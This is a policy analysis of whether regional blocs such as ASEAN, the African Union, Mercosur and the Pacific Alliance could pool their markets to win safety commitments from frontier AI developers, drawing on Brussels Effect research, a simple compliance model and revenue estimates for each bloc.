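# Whether small states gain leverage over frontier AI by pooling their regulatory markets

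## The question, the states and the companies

States pool their regulatory markets when they agree on one condition for doing business in all of them, so that a company that refuses it loses access to them all. The 27 countries of the European Union have regulated this way for decades. It is an open question whether poorer and less closely integrated groups of states could do the same to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Four candidates are the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the African Union, Mercosur and the Pacific Alliance. They would seek *safety commitments*, which are promises or duties to test a model, limit what it does, report incidents or accept outside checks.

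Nearly all frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the United States or China. Every other government deals with them from outside, as a customer and as a regulator of how AI is used. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) says such a government must deal with models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax".

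A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many different tasks, such as writing code, translating and answering questions. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that trains frontier models. Where the frontier begins is a matter of convention. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that counts a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By that measure, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere, the best-known developers outside the two leading countries, are not frontier developers.

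### Who builds frontier models

The American frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). China's leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the two countries have about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty of the top-ranked models. Both figures come from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records, gives a slightly lower combined share of computing power. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which still leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world.

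The field is slightly wider for "notable" models, a looser category. The United States produced 59 in 2025 and China 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). South Korea had eight, a figure that Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) takes from the Korean science ministry.

How far Chinese models trail American ones depends on the measure. Using a capability index that combines many tests, with data to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models followed after seven months on average, never sooner than four or later than fourteen. Stanford HAI (2026) put the lead of the best American model at only 2.7% in March 2026, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that by July Moonshot had released a model that matched Anthropic's and OpenAI's on key benchmarks.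 Tests of hacking ability show a wider gap. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when British and American government evaluators ran the same Moonshot model, Kimi K3, through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. A lag of some months seems a fair summary. It matters for bargaining because a bloc that shut out the American developers would have to make do with whatever the Chinese ones offered.

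The gap in revenue is much wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A threat to developers' sales therefore mostly affects American companies for now.

### How other countries use the models

In the first quarter of 2026, 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, according to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Outside the United States and China, most of those people depend on a model that a foreign company trained. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, place the ways of getting access to a model on a scale from closed to open.

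The simplest way to use a model is through an app or website. The user types a question, and the developer's computers run the model and send back an answer. A business that wants the model inside its own product uses an *application programming interface* (API), which lets its software send requests to the model automatically. Some developers also let customers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own data. A business or public body that uses someone else's model in its own service is a *deployer*. A bank in Jakarta that builds a customer-service assistant on Claude would be one.

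Many deployers buy the same models through a cloud platform, a company that rents out computing power. This adds a supplier but leaves deployers only slightly less dependent on the developer. If the developer has to withdraw a model, its customers on the cloud platforms lose it at the same time, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out.

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its weights, the trained parameters that turn an input into an answer. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, run it, alter it and pass it on. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall it, and users can remove its safeguards far more easily than those of a closed model. A company can also serve an open-weight model to the public without having trained it. The OECD distinguishes developers from providers, which offer a finished model through an API, and its figures show that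 providers in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore have the largest offerings of open-weight models. Singapore, an ASEAN member, therefore already hosts a good part of the trade in models that others have trained.

Several leading Chinese models are open-weight, and their low prices help them spread. DeepSeek's popularity has surged across Africa, where partnerships with firms such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei promote it, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026).

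### The four blocs, and what "small" means

A *regional bloc* is a group of states with a standing agreement to coordinate trade or regulation.

| Bloc | Members | Most populous member |
|---|---|---|
| ASEAN (founded 1967) | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste, Vietnam | Indonesia |
| African Union (launched 2002) | 55 members, covering the whole continent | Nigeria |
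| Mercosur (founded 1991) | Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Paraguay, Uruguay; the others have suspended Venezuela | Brazil |
| Pacific Alliance (founded 2011) | Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru | Mexico |

That makes 76 members on paper, but the number is smaller in practice because Mercosur has suspended Venezuela and the African Union has suspended several members after military coups. The blocs also differ greatly in how far they can bind their member states.

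The "small" states in this report vary widely in population. Indonesia has more than 280 million people, Brazil and Nigeria more than 200 million each, Mexico about 130 million, and Brunei fewer than half a million. None of them hosts a frontier developer, so none can regulate a model at the point where a company trains it. Schwab and colleagues define "AI middle powers" the same way, by position rather than wealth, so their sample of twenty jurisdictions includes Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore and South Africa. All four blocs have at least one member in the sample.

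Those seven have enacted modest rules so far. Across the whole sample, only 22% of the relevant provisions are in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the European Union legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the more demanding rules for providers. Still, if ASEAN or Mercosur made testing a condition of market entry, the bloc would be requiring something that none of its members in the sample yet requires alone.

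### Two meanings of access

Writers on AI policy use "access" for two things that different parties control.

*Market access* is a state's permission for a company to offer its service in the country. The government can attach an *access condition*, a requirement the company must meet before offering the service, and can order internet providers, app stores or banks to cut off a company that ignores the condition.

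*Model access* is a country's ability to use a model. It is controlled by the developer and by the developer's *home government*, the government of the country where the developer is headquartered. According to Brookings, for example, a US export-control order in June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from all users, both in the US and abroad.

A bloc that pools its markets would offer market access in exchange for safety commitments. But it cannot refuse a company entry without also cutting its own hospitals, banks and programmers off from that company's models, and the company can estimate how much that would hurt the bloc. A company that is determined not to comply can even withhold the model first.

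Open-weight models weaken both kinds of control. Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can take back a copy already on a server in Nairobi. But a developer that gives its weights away may also have no local sales to lose, in which case a government can regulate only the local providers and deployers.

### Developer states and deployer states

Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer (2024), in *Global AI Governance*, apply the distinction between developers and deployers to whole countries. *Developer states* host the companies that train general-purpose models. They count between two and four of these, depending on how one classifies countries such as France. Nearly all other countries are *deployer states*, where businesses adapt and use models from elsewhere. Some countries fall into a grey zone between the two because their firms modify foreign models so heavily that the law might treat those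 firms as developers too.

The distinction matters for enforcement. International law often permits a deployer state to regulate foreign developers, but a small state usually cannot reach the people responsible or the company's assets. It can reach local deployers. Hacker and colleagues also expect deployers to be numerous and fairly small. That would make them easier to police than a few very large firms, because firms that follow the rules will want the authorities to catch competitors that don't, and the regulator has a better chance of hiring staff who understand the technology. Deployers also have a reason to favor rules for the developers that supply them, since they would get safer products and could share the liability.

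This argument is persuasive when a bank or ministry builds on an API, but weaker when someone in Lima uses a chatbot app, because no Peruvian deployer stands between that user and the foreign developer. The three also concede that some risks cannot be dealt with at deployment. If a model can help someone build a weapon, that ability comes from its training, and rules for deployers will not remove it.

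For those risks, deployer states need influence over developers, and here Hacker and colleagues come close to the argument for pooling. They write that only a few "regulatory oligarchs" have managed to enforce digital rules abroad, and that the rest can influence developers only by cooperating. They mention that states could combine their demand as buyers, but doubt that this would work. They prefer coalitions inside international standards bodies, where each national member usually has one vote regardless of size. Their closing installment concludes that regulating the big developers will probably remain the privilege of a few powerful countries.

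### The claim and what it requires

The strongest argument for pooling is that a frontier developer can ignore one small state, whose customers bring in too little money to justify changing anything, but not thirty acting together. Meeting a single common rule costs the developer roughly the same whether the rule covers Uruguay alone or a continent, while the sales at risk grow with every state that joins. The developer also loses the chance to play neighboring governments off against each other.

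Supporters can point to Europe, where access to the market has changed how large American technology companies behave, as Brookings acknowledges. Some European rules have also spread worldwide, a pattern scholars call the Brussels Effect. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) supports the general idea, listing sharing sovereignty with other countries to amplify influence as one of four strategies.

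The analyst Anton Leicht thinks such hopes are misplaced. According to Schwab and colleagues, he argues that the EU's AI Act has been repeatedly delayed and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He also argues that Washington treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity, and that Europe's earlier technology rules spread when few politicians were paying attention, which is no longer the case. Leicht thinks these states should concentrate on how their own people and firms use AI. His argument is about middle powers in general, but it applies more strongly to blocs that lack Europe's money and common institutions.

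Whether he is right about them depends on five requirements. A pooled threat needs all of them.

1. The market has to matter to the company. If a developer expects to earn less in the bloc than compliance would cost, it will leave, or never open for business there.
2. The condition has to reach the model. A developer may be able to satisfy a local rule with extra paperwork or a local filter while it trains exactly the model it would have trained anyway.
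3. The bloc has to stay together. A company that faces a united front has good reason to offer one member a data center or cheap subscriptions in return for an exemption.
4. The bloc has to be able to enforce the condition, which takes people who can judge a safety test and a legal power to stop a service that fails it. Almost every evaluation body that Schwab and colleagues mapped lacks the power to act on its findings.
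5. The bloc has to withstand retaliation. Brookings warns that Washington could answer even a carefully framed coalition of richer states with pressure over chip licenses, cloud contracts and security ties.

Progress on one of these can set back another. Each new member enlarges the market but also gives companies and superpowers another government to win over. A stricter condition may change the model more, but it costs the developer more to meet, so the bloc needs a larger market to make compliance the cheaper choice.

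## When a company complies with a condition and when it leaves

Most of what scholars know about companies yielding to foreign regulators comes from studying the European Union. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels Effect. The effect is *de facto* when companies voluntarily apply an EU rule in other countries, and *de jure* when other governments copy the rule into law. The de facto form can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already meets a strict rule has reason to lobby its own government to impose it on competitors. Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU needs no treaties or foreign cooperation to produce the effect, and that no other jurisdiction had comparable power across so many areas of law.

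### Bradford's five conditions

*Exporting Standards* (Bradford 2014) lists five things a jurisdiction needs to export its standards: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, a willingness to set strict rules, targets that cannot move away, and products that companies cannot easily vary from place to place.

Market size matters because a company will adapt its product only if access to the market is worth more than the adaptation costs. Population and GDP are rough guides to the value of access. A better guide is how much the company sells there compared with elsewhere, and whether it could replace those sales in another country. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese carmakers adjusted because they sold many there.

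In Cato Unbound (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner summarized his theory that the governments of large markets, then the United States and the EU, make the rules that everyone else follows. Smaller states can hold up a decision in a body such as the United Nations, but the great powers then take the matter elsewhere. In 2001, for example, developing countries won a public-health exception to the World Trade Organization's rules on intellectual property, and Washington responded by signing bilateral trade deals with stricter terms. The theory is discouraging for small states that act alone or rely on their votes. But pooling could still help them, since the EU is itself a pool of mostly small and medium-sized markets.

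*Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) argues that a large market gives a government only potential power, and that using it requires *regulatory capacity*, the ability to write, monitor and enforce market rules. The paper divides this capacity into expertise (trained staff and a budget), coherence (one agency clearly in charge) and the legal authority to punish, most directly by barring a firm from the market. It multiplies these components instead of adding them, so a regulator with excellent staff but no power to punish has no regulatory capacity.

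Bach and Newman (2007) base their argument partly on evidence from stock markets. Between 1983 and 1991, American stock markets went from almost five times the size of Europe's main ones to less than twice their size. The United States began exporting its ban on insider trading in that period, when its influence should have faded if size decided everything. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges had such a ban, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. Europe started to win concessions from American regulators around 2002, after several years in which relative market size had barely changed. Bach and Newman attribute Europe's growing influence in many sectors to the regulatory institutions it had built. Since these contests were between very large markets, they don't show whether a capable regulator can make up for a small market.

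Bradford accepts that capacity matters, because only a jurisdiction that can shut out firms that break its rules can force them to adjust. She cites Bach and Newman and the political scientist Chad Damro, who describes the EU's power as that of a large, regulated market.

Capacity is of little use to a government that doesn't want strict rules. The strictest rule spreads because a company that meets it usually meets the laxer ones too. Bradford links demand for strict rules to income, since rich countries can better afford to protect consumers at the expense of company profits. For this reason, and because institutions take time to build, Bradford expects emerging markets to have less influence over rules than their size suggests. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) said that even in China, consumption per person was still too low for people to demand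 protection as Europeans do. Most members of ASEAN and the African Union are poorer than China. But income may be a poor guide to AI policy, given what Kenya and Nigeria are drafting.

Members must also want the same thing. The EU has had little influence on corporate tax because its members disagree about it. When Bradford wrote, Ireland taxed companies at 12.5% and France at 34%.

The next condition is that the rule applies to something that can't easily move. If a government taxes financial trades heavily, traders can move to another city, and a shipowner who dislikes one country's rules can fly another's flag. Consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company must either serve them on the government's terms or give them up. A bloc can therefore attach an AI safety condition to serving its residents without much fear that they will emigrate. If it attaches the condition to building data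 centers, the investor can build in another country.

With these four conditions in place, a jurisdiction can regulate foreign companies within its own market. Its rules affect what a company does elsewhere only if the company's product or conduct is *non-divisible*, meaning that it is impractical to follow the rules in one place and do something else in others. Bradford distinguishes several reasons for this. One is legal, as when companies merge worldwide, since they cannot merge in some countries and stay separate in others. Another is technical, as when engineers have built a privacy setting deep into a service. A third is economic, as when one production line costs less than two. Some companies also want a uniform global brand, or would rather not tell customers in one country that they get less protection than Europeans do.

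### The company's calculation

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, split the company's response into two decisions. The company decides whether to stay in the regulated market and, if it stays, whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or keep a separate version for that market. Selling one version saves the cost of running two, but customers elsewhere may like the compliant version less, and it may cost more to supply. The absolute size of the regulated market mostly determines whether the company stays, and its size relative to the rest of the world helps determine whether the company changes its product everywhere. They add that in practice the company makes both decisions together, staying if either option is better than leaving.

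For a group of small states, a simple inequality captures the choice. The company complies when

*n*(1 − λ)π ≥ *F* + *P*

where

- *n* is the number of equal-sized markets acting together;
- π is the yearly profit the company makes in each;
- λ is the share of that profit it would keep despite a block, for example from customers who disguise their location or buy through a foreign subsidiary;
- *F* is the yearly cost of complying, such as testing, paperwork and staff;
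- *P* is the yearly cost of what follows elsewhere, because other countries demand the same or because the company has to change the model everywhere.

The left side is what the company loses by leaving, and the right side is what it loses by complying. Profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving those customers, so a company that loses money overall can still be worse off if it leaves. One-off costs have to be spread over the years the company expects to sell.

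Suppose, using invented numbers, that π is $30 million, λ is 0.2, *F* is $40 million and *P* is $100 million. A single state puts $24 million at stake (80% of $30 million), while complying costs $140 million, so the company leaves. Ten states put $240 million at stake, so the company complies. The smallest group that succeeds has six members, since five put only $120 million at stake and six put $144 million.

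Now suppose the condition forces the company to change its model worldwide, which raises *P* to $500 million. Complying then costs $540 million, and even the ten states cannot get the company to comply.

| States acting together | Profit at stake (invented figures) | Complying costs $140m | Complying costs $540m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $24m | leaves | leaves |
| 5 | $120m | leaves | leaves |
| 6 | $144m | complies | leaves |
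| 10 | $240m | complies | leaves |
| 23 | $552m | complies | complies |

The *compliance threshold* is the market value above which meeting a condition costs the company less than leaving. Expressed as yearly profit from the whole bloc, it equals (*F* + *P*)/(1 − λ). In the example, the threshold is $175 million for the cheaper condition and $675 million for the one that changes the model worldwide. Comparing the real markets of the four blocs with such a threshold requires data.

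Bradford's last condition, non-divisibility, therefore works differently for a small bloc than for the EU. It spreads European rules abroad because hardly any company can afford to leave Europe. A company can afford to leave a small bloc, and if its product is non-divisible, complying there means bearing the cost everywhere, which gives it a reason to leave. If the company can instead keep a separate version for the bloc, *P* falls to roughly the cost of maintaining that version. The bloc is then more likely to get compliance, but the model used elsewhere does not change. Siegmann and Anderljung expect separate versions to be expensive when a rule affects an early stage of development, because the company must run two technical systems side by side. Researchers disagree about how often this is true of AI.

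Pooling only works this well if the states agree on one rule. If ten states each required a different $40 million test, the company would leave all ten, because each test would cost more than the $24 million of profit it protected. A common rule also lets the company reuse its paperwork. Compliance is cheapest when the bloc copies a rule that the company already follows in Europe, since both *F* and *P* may then be close to zero. The bloc would gain less from such a rule, mainly the right to check compliance itself and to punish failures locally.

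λ accounts for enforcement. Bach and Newman point out that market size sets the most a company can lose, while the chance of losing it depends on whether the regulator can detect a violation and act on it. If weak blocking let the company keep 60% of its profit in the example, each state would put only $12 million at stake, and ten states together would not threaten enough profit to secure even the cheaper condition. If the company could keep all of its profit, no number of states would be enough.

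Real markets differ in size, so the left side is a sum in which one large member may outweigh several small ones. If a group only just reaches the threshold, its threat fails when any member drops out, whereas the ten states in the example could lose four. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company with large revenue in a market is more willing to pay the fixed costs of compliance, and that having fewer competitors leaves more revenue for each company. Complying with a bloc's condition might therefore be worthwhile for the leading developer but not for a smaller rival, in which case the condition would protect the leader from competition.

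### Whether the bloc would carry out its threat

The inequality assumes that the company expects the bloc to act, which it may doubt because a block also hurts the bloc's own users.

In bargaining theory, an *outside option* is what a party gets if no agreement is reached. Bach and Newman describe its importance in international aviation. After the Second World War, airliners had to land often to refuel, and Britain controlled many of the landing places and could close them to American planes if talks failed. The balance shifted once aircraft needed fewer stops, without either government having to bargain more skillfully. The landing places lost much of their value, and the United States could use its much larger share of the aviation market to shape the rules.

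A bloc's threat is credible only if its members would rather go without the service than accept it with no conditions. Let *V* be the value of the service to them, *H* the harm they expect from it if the company makes no safety commitment, and *S* the value of whatever they would use instead, after subtracting any harm from that. The members would carry out the threat if

*S* ≥ *V* − *H*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot and its API are worth $2 billion a year to the ten states and that the best substitute is worth $1.7 billion. Blocking the service would cost them $300 million a year, so they will do it only if they estimate the harm from the unconditioned service at $300 million a year or more. A company that believes their estimate is $50 million can refuse the condition and wait for them to give in, even though it would lose $240 million a year if they kept the block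 in place.

The threat works only if the company prefers complying to leaving and the members prefer a block to unconditional access. If the members are willing to block but the company would rather leave than comply, it leaves and they make do with the substitute. This may still be a reasonable result for them, but they gain no influence over the model. If the company would rather comply than leave but the members would rather grant unconditional access than block, the company has a reason to refuse the condition and wait for them to back down.

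For a bloc's threat to work, the company must have enough to lose and the bloc must be able to do without the service, but these requirements conflict. As hospitals, banks and ministries build on the service, the company earns more from the bloc and has more to lose, but the bloc also finds the service harder to give up. A government can threaten a company most easily before the country's economy depends on its product. Sales are still small at that stage, so the threat has to rely on the profit the company hopes to make later.

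If a rival offers something nearly as good, the bloc loses little by blocking a developer, and that developer has to worry about losing its customers for good. The substitute helps the bloc most when the rival accepts the same condition. An open-weight model with no commitments attached would keep the bloc's businesses running, but it might bring back the risk that the bloc wanted to reduce.

A bloc can also make its threat more believable by limiting its own discretion, for instance by passing a law that automatically suspends a service when the company misses a test. Bach and Newman's emphasis on coherence applies here because a regulator's threat is less believable if another ministry can overrule it. A bloc that expects to deal with many developers may even block one company's service at some harm to itself so that the next company takes its threat seriously.

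### What researchers expected for AI

In August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Siegmann and Anderljung used the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act to examine whether the law would spread abroad as the EU's privacy law had. Europe's share of the world AI market was about 20% by spending. It would be 22% if it matched the EU's share of the software market, and 15% if it matched the EU's share of world output. They settled on at least 15%, which they judged large enough to keep most multinational companies in Europe.

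They expected only some of the Act's rules to spread. The strongest candidates were the rules for "high-risk" systems sold by multinational companies, such as medical devices and software for managing workers. According to the Commission, all high-risk systems made up only 5–15% of the EU's AI market. Duties to manage risks, keep records and make systems secure seemed more likely to spread than outright bans, which only remove a product from Europe. Companies could easily limit chatbot disclosure notices to European customers, unless people elsewhere came to see the notices as a mark of quality.

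Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's rules could affect foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products depend, worldwide if developers could not comply without fundamental changes and if the market for high-risk uses grew large. They also thought that smaller countries with close trade ties to the EU were likely to copy parts of the law.

Lancieri (2025) is less optimistic in *AI regulation*, which treats regulation as a contest in which governments use their rules to promote national interests and companies try to turn those rules to their own advantage. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold summarize how this works within a single country. The government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either steps up enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and a company under pressure may withdraw from the country altogether.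 Google left China rather than accept its censorship rules, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. When a company withdraws, the country keeps its rules but may lose access to the best technology.

Companies can exploit small differences between countries' rules, but large differences force them to build separate products and lose the savings from selling one worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues think governments now care enough about economic sovereignty and national security to accept those losses. They expect "strategic fragmentation", with each jurisdiction insisting on its own rules where the stakes are highest, and consider a Brussels Effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term.

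Others have reached similar conclusions for different reasons. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) points out that many countries now want their own models, trained on their own languages, and that the United States and China compete with subsidies and export controls, which the EU finds hard to match. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) stresses that the risks of AI are less well understood than those of earlier digital services, so governments are more likely to borrow selectively from one another than to adopt a single set of rules. It also reports that pressure from the American government and European companies led the Commission to consider pausing the Act. Because of repeated delays since then, Siegmann and Anderljung's forecast has not been fully tested.

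The pessimists are more convincing about worldwide standards, because politics has moved the way they describe, than about regional blocs. A bloc that wants incident reports or a local safety test needs companies to adapt in its own market, and Lancieri and colleagues treat this as a normal outcome when evasion costs more than compliance. They also expect groups of countries with similar interests, most likely American allies and partners, to align their rules, because fragmentation is expensive for everyone. Companies may welcome this, since one regional rule is cheaper to follow than ten national ones. A condition that would change the model itself is harder to impose, because the bloc would need either a market large enough to cover the worldwide cost or other countries that already demand the same change.

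## How much the four regional markets are worth to AI companies

AI developers rarely say how much they earn in a particular region, so an estimate has to start from the size of each economy. The table gives rounded figures for 2025, based on the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 estimates and United Nations population data, except for California's GDP, which is the US government's figure for 2024. Mercosur's total excludes Venezuela, and the African Union's includes its suspended members.

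| Market | Population (millions) | GDP ($ trillion) | Share of world GDP | Largest economy and its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 700 | 4.2 | 3.6% | Indonesia, 35% |
| African Union | 1,550 | 3.1 | 2.6% | South Africa, 14% |
| Mercosur | 280 | 3.1 | 2.7% | Brazil, 72% |
| Pacific Alliance | 240 | 3.0 | 2.5% | Mexico, 63% |
| European Union | 450 | 21.1 | 18% | Germany, 24% |
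| India | 1,460 | 4.1 | 3.5% | – |
| California | 39 | 4.1 | 3.7% | – |

These figures use market exchange rates because a developer has to convert its local income into dollars. Adjusting for local prices would overstate what all four blocs are worth to a foreign seller. Together the blocs have about a third of the world's people and 11% of its output, so even all four acting jointly would represent a smaller economy than the EU. ASEAN, India and California have similar output, but California also has leverage unrelated to sales because several developers are headquartered there.

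### What pooling adds for each member

One country makes up most of the market in both Mercosur and the Pacific Alliance. The rest of Mercosur adds about two-fifths to Brazil's market, and the rest of the Pacific Alliance adds about three-fifths to Mexico's. Pooling with the rest of ASEAN nearly triples Indonesia's market, and pooling with the rest of the African Union increases South Africa's sevenfold. Mercosur's market is 37 times the size of Uruguay's.

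The members that gain least from pooling are therefore the ones whose absence would weaken the bloc most. Without Brazil, Mercosur has 0.7% of world output. Brazil could reasonably prefer a rule it writes and enforces itself to a regional compromise covering a somewhat larger market. The African Union, by contrast, could lose any one member without much damage, but it takes five countries (South Africa, Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria and Morocco) to make up half of its output.

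The member with the largest GDP may also not be the one that matters most to an AI company. Microsoft reported that 61% of working-age people in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, the second-highest share in the world. The average was about 25% in the richer countries that Microsoft groups as the Global North and 14% in the Global South.

Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 covers only Claude. It divides each country's share of conversations by its share of the world's working-age population, so a score of 1 means the two shares are equal. Singapore scored about 4.6, Indonesia 0.36 and Nigeria 0.2. These scores imply that Singapore's six million people used Claude, in total, about a quarter as much as Indonesia's 285 million. An ASEAN condition that left out Singapore would lose only 14% of the bloc's GDP, but probably a good deal more of its AI spending.

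### Many users, little revenue

Poorer countries account for a large and growing share of chatbot users. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, according to the research firm Sacra's profile *Anthropic*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that the user base is becoming more global. India now has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country, and their number has doubled since January, but the head of OpenAI's Indian business says that turning that use into paid subscriptions is a challenge, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026).

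Price is part of the explanation. A standard $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, which is about 0.3% of GDP per person in the United States, 5% in Indonesia and 20% in Nigeria. Most people with lower incomes stay on the free version. OpenAI also sells a cheaper plan, Go, which it introduced in Indonesia in 2025 at about $4.50 a month, so a Go subscriber there brings in less than a quarter as much as a standard subscriber.

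The main reason is that most of the money comes from businesses. Subscriptions supplied only 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and metered use supplied the rest. About 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 in a year brought in 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the other 26%. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, according to Sacra. All four blocs combined would account for less than that if they spent in proportion to their GDP. Business customers also supply more than half of OpenAI's revenue, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*.

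Brazil may be an exception among the larger members. *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (吳, 2026) summarizes Sensor Tower data showing that ChatGPT earned more from in-app purchases in Brazil than any other app in the third quarter of 2026, as it did in the United States, Japan, Britain and France. Brazil also ranked third in total use of Claude in Anthropic's 2025 index, behind the United States and India. It accounted for just under 4% of use, about twice its share of world output.

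### An estimate for each bloc

OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales pace extended over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If that revenue were spread across the world in proportion to GDP, each bloc would supply roughly 3% of it, or about $1.5 billion a year.

Revenue probably leans more toward the United States than that. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a short item on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), citing the company's IPO filing. The second column below assumes that OpenAI has the same split and that its foreign revenue is divided among countries in proportion to GDP, excluding China, where it does not offer ChatGPT. The third column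 assumes that businesses in these blocs spend a smaller share of their income on AI than those in Europe or Japan, and halves those figures as a guess at the difference.

| Bloc | Revenue follows world GDP | A third of revenue comes from abroad | The same, but the bloc spends half as much per dollar of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | $1.8bn | $1.0bn | $0.5bn |
| African Union | $1.3bn | $0.8bn | $0.4bn |
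| Mercosur | $1.3bn | $0.8bn | $0.4bn |
| Pacific Alliance | $1.3bn | $0.7bn | $0.4bn |
| All four | $5.7bn | $3.3bn | $1.7bn |

For ASEAN and the two Latin American blocs, the middle column seems most plausible. OpenAI sells more to consumers than Anthropic does, and consumers are more evenly spread around the world than large corporate accounts. For the African Union, even the last column may be too high. Anthropic's annualized revenue was higher, at about $80 billion at the end of October, so the same method puts its revenue at about $1.7 billion from ASEAN and $1.2 billion from each of the other three.

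Leaving would cost a developer only its profit on these sales. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that computing and infrastructure took 48% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Sacra's figures imply 58% for the third quarter. Those costs also include developing new models, which the company would have to pay for anyway. If the lost profit were half of the revenue from a bloc, OpenAI would lose between $200 million and $900 million a year by leaving. The loss would be at or below the bottom of that range for a bloc with a great many free users, who cost money to serve and pay nothing.

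AI companies would also keep some of the revenue after a block. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to the same Chinese report. A multinational that buys Claude through one of these partners for its offices in São Paulo may be able to move the contract to another country.

### Why a company might stay for the growth

Current revenue understates what a company hopes to earn. Free users may pay later, and advertising can make some money from those who never do. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and Go versions. Advertisers will pay less to reach users in the four blocs than to reach Americans, but the blocs have many users.

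Investors are also paying for growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which is 25 times its annualized revenue. If investors valued sales in ASEAN at the same multiple, losing $1 billion of them would lower the company's value by $25 billion. They might use a lower multiple, because revenue from poorer countries may be less profitable. Still, a company that plans to list its shares would not want to tell investors that it had abandoned a region of 700 million people to a Chinese competitor.

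Losing a regional market matters less to a company that is growing quickly elsewhere. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October. At that pace, new sales would replace all of its ASEAN revenue within about two weeks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue did not grow in October and November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. At the end of 2026, OpenAI would therefore probably be more reluctant than Anthropic to leave a bloc's market.

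### When computing capacity is scarce

If an AI developer has spare computing capacity, leaving a bloc costs it the profit it made there. If its computers are full and other customers are waiting, it can sell them the freed capacity and lose only the difference between what the two groups would pay.

Suppose a bloc brings in $1 billion a year and costs $400 million to serve. If the company has spare computing capacity, leaving the bloc would cost it $600 million a year in lost profit. If customers elsewhere would pay $900 million for the same computing time, leaving would cost it only $100 million. The company could make more money by leaving if free users took up much of the capacity serving the bloc.

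Anthropic was close to this position in the third quarter of 2026. It bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at higher prices and went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it had stopped serving a bloc that used 2% of its computing, it could have cut that quarter's computing bill by about $200 million at average cost, and by more if it gave up the most expensive capacity first.

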